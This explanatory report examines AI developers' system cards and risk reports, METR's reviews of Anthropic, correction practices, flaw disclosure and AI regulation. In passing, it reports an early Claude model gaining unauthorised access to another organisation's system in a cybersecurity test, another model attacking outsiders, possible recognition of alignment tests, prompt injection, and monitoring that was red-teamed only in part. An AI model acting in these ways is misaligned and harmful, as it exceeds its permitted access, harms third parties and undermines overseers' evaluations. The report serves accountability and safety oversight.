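Some of the evidence had little bearing on the claim it was meant to support. For example, Anthropic cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads) as a sign that it would struggle with complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

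The review also uncovered a mistake in Anthropic's account of the model's training. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. If it had, innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime.

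METR could not check everything it was told. It planned to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, but by publication it had interviewed only one, and it found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. The redactions were small and marked in the text, and METR considered them justified.

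For the second review, METR (2026) received a version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that included five passages withheld from the public. It reviewed both the report as published on 11 February and a revision from 3 March, and advised readers to use its review of the earlier version. METR's main concern was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment assessment as a test, which would weaken the results. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

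In January 2026, before Opus 4.6 was released, an early version of the model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Nobody noticed the incident at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company missed it when it searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents in July, then found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

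METR's remark about public use was still correct, since this happened in a test. But the discovery shows that "no known incidents" can mean that incidents occurred where nobody had looked. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, examines the argument about automated research. The central survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets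 the threshold as defined."

This was inaccurate. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR proposed saying that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The correction barely changes the total, but readers would most want to see an answer like the missing one, because that person's first response had pointed towards more risk.

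The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen that option. Their answers are therefore compatible with any probability from zero to almost 50%, a range far too wide to support "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

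The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that their responses would help decide whether the model had reached its next risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. This can bias a result even if nobody feels pressured, because people who overestimated the model can correct their answers but people who underestimated it can't. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

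Even a better survey would have left the argument incomplete. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of experts in each field.

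METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do this kind of research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

Readers who look only for "critical" issues in METR's reviews can miss inadequate evidence, because METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion. Here, METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of outside evidence, so it recorded no critical issues. It said it would probably have recorded some without that outside evidence.

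METR also published a second version of the review, in which it assumed Anthropic would correct the statement about the missing answer. That version's summary says METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the original problem appears only in an appendix.

The May review shows why a correct conclusion is a poor test of a risk report. Most models so far have not caused a catastrophe, so a developer who wrote "very low" every time without testing anything would usually have been right. The months of public use that reassured METR came after Anthropic had decided to release Opus 4.6, so they could not have justified that decision. A better test is whether the report would have read differently if the model had been dangerous. With answer options as broad as these, it might not have. The problem is worse for a model that a company uses only internally, because it has no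 record of public use to make up for weak evidence.

### Eleven months without filters

METR's May review did not cover the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. One of those sections contained a risk rating of "very low". Anthropic changed that rating to "low" in August, after disclosing that its bioweapons filters had been off on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude.

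Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from those platforms, where about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped someone with harmful intentions. The internal setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that reviewers would have seen. The February report had not considered these platforms.

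To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to test the model's safety | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

Staff read all 62 of the others and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That conclusion is reasonable if Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered, but staff would not have seen any harmful exchange it missed in this check.

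The lack of evident harm does not justify the original rating, which depended on safeguards that were not fully in place. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report disclosed another failure on these platforms, which an outside tip revealed in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without filters that block biological requests.

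The February report did not mention the platforms, so a reviewer who checked only its reasoning would probably have missed the gap. The reviewer would have been more likely to find it by asking Anthropic to list every way to access its models and to confirm that the filters worked on each. METR's 2025 list of assumptions served a similar purpose for training.

Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misalignment from very low to low. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it kept its rating for automated research at low, but with noticeably less conviction.

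Anthropic's conclusion about new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depended partly on a change in how it defined the risk threshold. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It might have had to conclude that they met the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model may be about to cross a threshold.

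Anthropic published a critical review of the misalignment section of its report, written by Claude Mythos 5, a model with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review called the section largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that some test material had leaked into training data, and objected to the complete removal of an incident it described as especially informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. This disclosure is useful, but a developer's own model can't provide independent review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so when this one came out.

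### The two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report and had much more information for one than for the other. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

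In the misalignment section, Anthropic claims to have considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and it examines eight of them. Mowshowitz objects that ruling these out is weak evidence about other dangers, because Anthropic had prepared for these eight in particular. He also disputes the claim that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned in most situations without anyone knowing. He argues that something that escaped detection for that long would be hard to limit. He still considers "low" a fair rating of the risk.

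The November review was part of a much deeper investigation, for which METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

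An early warning and an overall risk rating below "high" can both be correct, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But a reader who saw only the overall rating would miss the warning.

Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's companion assessment in November estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment and concluded that the threshold had been crossed. The two figures measure somewhat different things at different times, and METR's interval includes values well below two, so they don't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. But they make METR's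 objection from May look more important. A model that could not fully automate research might still accelerate it dramatically, and an argument that ruled out only full automation would have missed this.

### Do the complaints of 2025 still apply?

METR's reviews concern one company, but in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He wrote that they reported test results without explaining why those results implied safety, and that they often tested their models with weak elicitation.

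OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 had not already reached that point. The company also ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be sufficient.

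On elicitation, Stein-Perlman cited a Meta cybersecurity test on which other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion from a badly flawed test. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of another research test, although METR had got 0.51 from an older model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's and wanted an explanation either way. He acknowledged picking striking examples, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples are good evidence that weak elicitation happened, but not of how common it was.

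A reader of the post defended high thresholds for danger. The reader argued that tests leave out skills that real projects require, such as remembering work over long periods and learning from experience, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of limited use to an attacker. This may be true, but it supports the request for explanations. If a developer thinks an expert-level score is harmless for this reason, it can say so, and outsiders can then check whether newer models have gained those skills.

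The first complaint applies less to some documents from 2026. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave both the model's score on a test of research engineering and the much higher score it would expect from a model that could replace its researchers. That is the kind of explanation Stein-Perlman wanted. But the February survey had the fault he described, because its results could not support the conclusion. Better explanations of test scores will also help less as models become too capable for the tests to measure and companies rely more on judgement.

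For known biological weapons, Anthropic now treats its strongest models as potentially dangerous and relies on safeguards. It therefore has to show that the safeguards work everywhere people can use the models, rather than that a high score is harmless. The gap on the contractor platforms shows that a claim that they do can be wrong for months.

The complaint about elicitation is harder to check from outside. OpenAI accepts the underlying point in its 2026 advice to evaluators, but readers can't tell whether a developer followed such advice unless the model card describes the setup and budget.

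Stein-Perlman also complained that nobody held companies to account for how they ran and interpreted their tests. METR's reviews partly address this for Anthropic, but all five reviews of risk reports listed on METR's *Updates* page concern that company. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a 2025 review of the methods it used to test gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for dangerous abilities.

None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly to Stein-Perlman's post. Anthropic has responded to similar criticism from METR. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to add that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.6 system card that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

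## How are cards corrected after publication, and do outside findings reach them?

Developers correct a card by publishing a new version, sometimes with a changelog, a dated list of changes. Most of the corrections Anthropic listed in its 2026 cards fixed wording or lowered a score by less than one percentage point, but a few changed what the company claimed about risks and safeguards. Outside findings rarely appear in these lists. In a study of 179 serious outside findings, researchers found a specific and proportionate public response from the company concerned to only 25. They did not count fixes that companies made without crediting anyone.

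### What the changelogs contain

Anthropic prints its changelogs right after the title page. The table groups selected entries from them, and one dated addition to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, into five types.

| Kind of change | Card and date of entry | What the developer altered |
|---|---|---|
| Wording fix | Claude Opus 4.6, 6 February | "OSWorld" became "OSWorld-Verified", a more exact name for the test |
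| Wording fix | Claude Opus 4.8, 3 June | "a 1M token limit" became "an unlimited token budget" |
| Corrected score | Claude Opus 4.6, 10 February | A score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, fell from 70.7% to 70.6% |
| Corrected score | Claude Opus 4.6, 17 February | A score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after Anthropic found three more cases of cheating |
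| New evidence | Claude Sonnet 5, 10 July | Anthropic added instructions for reproducing a web research test |
| New evidence | GPT-5.6, 3 August | OpenAI added tests with an automated attacker |
| Withdrawn claim | Claude Mythos Preview, 8 April | Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model |
| Changed claim | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 25 June | Alignment risk in the summary went from "low" to "very low" |

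A small wording fix can matter more than a corrected score. By mid-June, the changelog of the Opus 4.8 card had one entry, which corrected the description of how Anthropic ran several agents together. The original wording implied that the agents achieved their results with a million tokens, when they had no token limit. Since a larger token budget can raise a score considerably, the mistake made the model look more efficient than the test had shown.

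Two corrections to the Fable 5 card fixed errors that could have misled its readers. Anthropic had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a test with images, that it had not yet made when it ran the model. The published scores did not change, but an outsider who followed the description could have got a different result and wrongly concluded that Anthropic's score was false. Anthropic also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high. Anyone who relied on the first version might have paid for extra reasoning that made the results worse.

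All these entries date from about the first five weeks after publication, and some from the first two days. They look more like late proofreading than maintenance that continues for as long as the model is in use, though later versions of some cards may contain more entries. All but one of the cards are Anthropic's, so they are a poor guide to how often other developers make corrections.

### Nine answers on BrowseComp

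BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but a model that comes across leaked answers can score well without doing the research. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 74.72%. On 6 March, after improving its method for detecting unintended solutions, Anthropic flagged nine more answers, marked them as wrong and lowered the score to 74.01%.

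Nine answers account for 0.71 points, so the test has about 1,270 questions. The 95% confidence interval for a test of that size extends about 2.4 points either side of the score, and the correction is well within it. The correction was still worth making because leaked answers can only raise a score, whereas sampling error can also lower it.

Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. It did the same for Opus 4.6, where three more flagged answers lowered the best score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The Opus 4.6 card also charts scores at different amounts of computing power, and Anthropic corrected only the highest score. If the other runs also contained unintended solutions, the chart now slightly understates the benefit of extra computing power.

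Anthropic used a different rule for the multi-agent configuration. It flagged 11 of Sonnet 4.6's answers, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model got five of them right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Opus 4.6 got eight of its 11 rerun questions right.

These reruns suggest that marking every flagged answer as wrong is too harsh. If Sonnet 4.6 had solved the same share of the nine single-agent questions on a second try, its corrected score would have been about 74.3%. The error is small and lowers the score of Anthropic's own model. But the two scores are now corrected by different rules, so part of the gap between one agent and several comes from the correction.

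The published figures also contain a small discrepancy. Six of the 11 answers from several agents turned out wrong, which should have lowered the score by about 0.47 points, but Anthropic lowered it by 0.55, or seven answers' worth. Readers can spot this because Anthropic published the old score, the new score and the number of answers affected. They could not have found the original problem without the records of what the model did during the test.

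### One word in a commitment

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic first wrote that it had committed to sabotage risk reports for "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". About five days after release, it changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card.

The extra word narrows the promise. A week later, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, which it did not regard as a frontier model because it did not broadly advance the state of the art. Anthropic wrote a short analysis of the model's sabotage risk instead of a full report. The first version of the promise might not have required a report either, since Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly below Opus 4.5 on two prominent coding tests. But a reader who had seen only that version could reasonably have expected a report on any later model more capable than Opus 4.5,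 including a cheaper one.

Anthropic handled this edit well because it quoted both versions and named the document that would show which was right. Anyone can compare the commitment with the earlier card.

Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The edit changed no scores, but it weakened the evidence that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, because a model that can't fool one component might still find a way around another.

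The original card for Mythos Preview included results from Eleos AI Research's assessment of the model's possible welfare. A day later, Anthropic corrected its account of them to match the latest version of Eleos's report. This is the clearest case in Anthropic's changelogs of outside work changing a card, though the card already included that assessment. No entry in the changelogs adds a weakness that an outsider discovered after release.

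### Why a correct card goes out of date

A card that was accurate when published can become wrong because the developer keeps changing the product. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a new safeguard against its use in developing rival frontier models. Two days later, it had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model, and it rewrote the descriptions throughout the card. It also removed a footnote that no longer applied, about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard.

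Some of Fable 5's other safeguards depend on a model that Anthropic can replace. For example, when they detect a request about cybersecurity, the Claude apps pass it to the most recent Opus model. At release this was Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Once Anthropic releases a stronger Opus model, that comparison no longer holds, even if Fable 5 and its card are unchanged.

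A weakness can also depend on the instructions a company adds to each conversation. Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the instructions on claude.ai, its own website, and planned to address the problem when training later models. Businesses that use the model through the API write their own instructions, so they can't assume the fix protects their users. A later change to the website's instructions could also bring the weakness back there.

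New attacks can make a test result obsolete even if the product doesn't change. OpenAI tested whether the GPT-5.6 models would obey malicious instructions hidden in data from connected apps. GPT-5.5 and two of the three new models had perfect scores on known attacks of this kind, so the test could no longer reveal differences between them or any remaining weaknesses. In its August addition, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks. OpenAI dated the new passage, so readers can tell which evidence it had published at release.

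Developers sometimes publish new scores for an older model in a newer model's card. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with recent versions of its earlier models, and warns that the earlier models' results may differ slightly from those in their original cards. It also says that scores outside the new table are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change.

HealthBench, the test of answers to health questions, shows how far a change in scoring can alter a comparison. Longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI now adjusts for length:

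| Model | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 is well ahead in the first column and behind in the second. Someone comparing an unadjusted score for GPT-5.1 with the adjusted score for GPT-5.6 Sol would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at health questions.

Cards can also become outdated when a company changes its definitions. Anthropic introduced a new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons after it had published the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It called the change a clarification and said it believed the arguments in those cards would also work under the new wording, but the cards' conclusions refer to a threshold the company no longer uses.

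Developers often publish later discoveries in documents separate from the model card. Anthropic did this with its account of how Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's July test and with its August risk report, which disclosed the gap in its bioweapons filters, so a copy of the Mythos 5 card saved in June contains neither disclosure.

### Unannounced edits and what archives can recover

A developer can replace a web page or a PDF without telling anyone. A changelog helps only if the developer lists every change that matters, and readers can't check this from the new version alone. Even a careful list may end with a general entry, such as Anthropic's "Minor formatting corrections and standardization" for Fable 5. Readers have to trust that they would also consider those changes minor.

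Outsiders can check whether a card has changed by comparing saved copies. Anthropic published the Sonnet 5 card on 30 June without a changelog. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, saved copies on 8 July and 14 July, and the second had a changelog with one entry, dated 10 July. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), the two copies differed in 251 sentences, mainly in spacing, punctuation and page numbers, with no apparent change to the safety findings.

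An automated comparison can therefore catch an edit that a changelog omits, but a person still has to read the differences because some are false alarms. For example, adding a page near the front shifts every later page number, which a program may count as dozens of edits. ConductAtlas (2026) also publishes each copy's hash, a code calculated from the copy's contents. If someone disputes what the card said on 8 July, a matching hash is strong evidence that a saved copy is genuine, though the hash can't recover the text if nobody kept a copy.

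Readers can also use a saved copy to check a developer's explanation of an edit. When Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the Fable 5 summary from "low" to "very low", it said it was correcting the summary to match the rest of the card. An earlier version preserved by a third party supports this explanation, because Anthropic (2026) had written "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section on misaligned AI.

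People can also mistake an old version of a card for the current one. Anthropic gave at least one earlier version of the Fable 5 card its own web address, so a link in an article or a contract may lead to text that the company has since corrected. Copies of the Mythos Preview card also differ. The 8 April version lists one round of corrections, while jc-aiwiki, an unofficial set of notes, mentions another on 14 April without explaining what changed. Anyone who cites a card should therefore give the version's date as well as the model's name.

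Hugging Face stores each model's files, including its card, with Git, which records every saved change, so readers can usually see what an edit to a card added or removed and when. The owner can still delete the files or rewrite the history. Readers also can't tell from Git why someone made a change unless that person wrote a useful explanation.

Red Hat, which sells open-source software, proposes that an AI system's card include a dated, running list of the security and safety problems its developer has fixed. A hospital that bought a system in March could check the list in September to see whether a weakness it had been working around had been fixed. Anthropic's changelogs, by contrast, mostly record changes to the document itself.

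### How an outsider reports a flaw

Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many companies give outsiders only an email address for reporting flaws. Some pay rewards, known as bug bounties, but often only for security problems. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may therefore have no suitable place to report it. Collecting the evidence may also have broken the company's terms of service, since broadly worded terms can prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection".

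Longpre and Appel summarised a 2025 paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. Its three main proposed remedies are a standard report, legal protection and a coordination centre.

The standard report would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the reporter would also measure how often they occur, which makes the report much more useful for checking a card. A screenshot of one invented court case shows only that the model can invent one, which the developer has probably already admitted. If a report shows that the model invented cases in response to 60 of 200 similar requests, the developer can compare that with the rate in its card.

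The legal protection, called a safe harbour, would be a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken its rules for such research. Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept anonymous reports, to stay in contact with whoever reported a flaw while reproducing and fixing it, and to extend bounties for security flaws to cover safety and trustworthiness.

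A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report of a flaw to everyone affected, including developers, the sites that host models and the businesses that build products on them. Many of those businesses are hard for a researcher to identify, because companies do not always disclose which model they use. The same attack often works on models from several developers, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Publishing the attack before anyone has fixed the flaw would help attackers. The centre would need strong security, because it would hold a valuable collection of unfixed flaws.

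Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive legal protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. The problem remained in September 2026, when the AI Evaluator Forum asked in an open letter for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

Bounties have made more progress. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported the results of its first week-long live bounty for prompt injection, and the Fable 5 card has a section on a bounty for its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI says it reproduces and mitigates the jailbreaks that people report in GPT-5.6, then tests again. These programmes concern attacks on a model or its safeguards, close to the narrow scope that Longpre and Appel wanted to widen. A user's finding that a model often miscalculates drug doses would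 fall outside them, because it is a serious limitation but not an attack.

None of the steps OpenAI describes includes updating the card. A company can handle a report well and fix the flaw without changing its published description of the model.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Four researchers tried to measure how companies and policymakers respond to outside evaluations. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues collected reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

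| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company | 154 (86.0%) |

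A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this definition, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%.

Policymakers did little more. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

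The 86% figure can include dangers that companies fixed, so it isn't the share they ignored. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to explain how to produce a toxin, and the developer blocks the method the following week with a better filter. If the developer announces only that it has "improved safeguards", the researchers would count no response. They also would not count OpenAI's general statement that it mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, because it doesn't link any fix to a particular report.

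Companies have reasons not to mention the link between a fix and an outside finding. Describing a fix in detail can help attackers look for a way around it, and crediting an evaluator draws attention to the original failure. A developer may also have learned of the same flaw from several sources, including its own staff. Evaluators often share their findings with a developer before publication, so the developer can fix a flaw before outsiders know about it. Findings from the summer of 2026 were also only a few months old, which left developers little time to respond.

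Unattributed fixes would have to be very common to change this result. Even if companies had quietly fixed 65 of the 154 problems, about half of the significant-risk findings would still have had no adequate response. The definition can also be too generous, since a company can announce a mitigation that doesn't work. The Belfer Center researchers rightly conclude only that there is little public evidence of companies consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify.

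That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a card, even if companies fix more than they announce, because an unannounced fix protects people from the flaw but leaves the public record just as uncertain. Suppose a user reads an outside report from March about a dangerous weakness, and the developer has published nothing about it since. The user can't tell whether the weakness remains, the developer has fixed it, or the developer disputes that it ever existed.

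The researchers looked for responses in public documents generally, so their figures do not show how many findings reached a system card. Evidence on the cards is less precise. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Some evaluators and companies publish fuller accounts elsewhere, but readers have to know to look for them. By some analyses, the quality of this reporting has declined over time.

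Publication rules can also keep a finding out of a card. GovAI assumes that embedded evaluators would give the developer's relevant staff their full findings, but it considers several options for what to tell the public. One is to disclose nothing, not even that an assessment took place. Another is to disclose the developer, purpose and dates of the assessment but not its results. This second option offers limited assurance and avoids leaking sensitive information, but readers would learn almost nothing about whether the statements in a card were true.

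The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those bodies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how this might work for AI. The company would have to document and justify its response to each finding, and submit this record to the evaluator and to a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix had not caused related problems.

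Each evaluation would also produce a public statement of what the evaluator had examined, the overall result and the limits of the work. Only the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, so the company could explain a fix in detail without publishing instructions for attackers. This would deal with the main ambiguity in the Belfer figures, because the oversight body would have a record of fixes that the company had never publicly credited to anyone. Users would benefit only if the public statement or a revised card listed which weaknesses the retest had found to be fixed, and in which version of the model.

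## What do laws and standards require?

A law can require a developer to publish information about a model, to make sure the information is accurate, or to let an outsider check it. These duties are separate, because a developer can publish a 300-page system card that contains serious errors, and even an accurate card may include nothing an outsider has checked.

As of December 2026, California requires developers to publish information about their models, but requires accuracy only on catastrophic risks and how developers manage them. New York will have nearly the same rules from 1 January 2027. The EU goes furthest on checking models, because the European Commission can test them itself and a voluntary code commits developers who sign it to using outside evaluators. But most of the documents the EU requires go to regulators and business customers. None of the three requires developers to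 publish a list of a model's weaknesses.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act in force; Code voluntary | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What must the developer document? | Training, testing and capabilities; under the Code, also a report on large-scale risks | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Same as California |
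| Who sees it? | Mostly regulators and businesses that build on the model | The public | The public |
| Must it name limitations? | Yes, to businesses that build on the model | No general duty | No general duty |
| When must it change? | Whenever it is out of date | With each new or substantially modified model | Same as California |
| Must an outsider test the model? | Usually, under the Code, with two exceptions; the Commission may also test it | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same as California |
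| Maximum penalty for a false statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Europe's documentation rules

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

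Article 53 of the Act requires developers to produce two sets of documents. One describes the model, its training and its test results, and regulators can ask to see it. The other is for businesses that build products on the model, and it must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. A software company that builds a tool for summarising patient notes is therefore entitled to learn the model's limitations, but Article 53 gives no such right to the hospital that buys the tool. It requires developers to publish only one document about the model itself, a summary of the training content.

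Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation". Developers that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires a model report for each model that poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The report must explain the risks, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer gives it to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

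The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's argument. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. Of the requirements in the three regimes, this comes closest to a duty to correct a risk assessment after release. A developer that discovered, as Anthropic did, that its bioweapons filters had been off on some platforms for months would probably have to update its report.

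### When Europe requires an outside test

Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory can skip this test only if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A signatory that can't find evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

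The first exception is weak because the developer makes the comparison before any outsider tests the model. If the developer's own tests underestimate what the model can do, the model may look similar to a safer one, and the developer may then skip the outside test that could have revealed the mistake. The second exception will matter less as the number of evaluators grows, but for now a developer could truthfully report that every suitable organisation was busy.

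The Code gives examples of the access that evaluators might need, including a model's internal states, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. But it calls only for "appropriate" access and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. A developer could therefore provide much less access than Charnock and colleagues propose and still argue that it had complied.

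### The Commission's own tests

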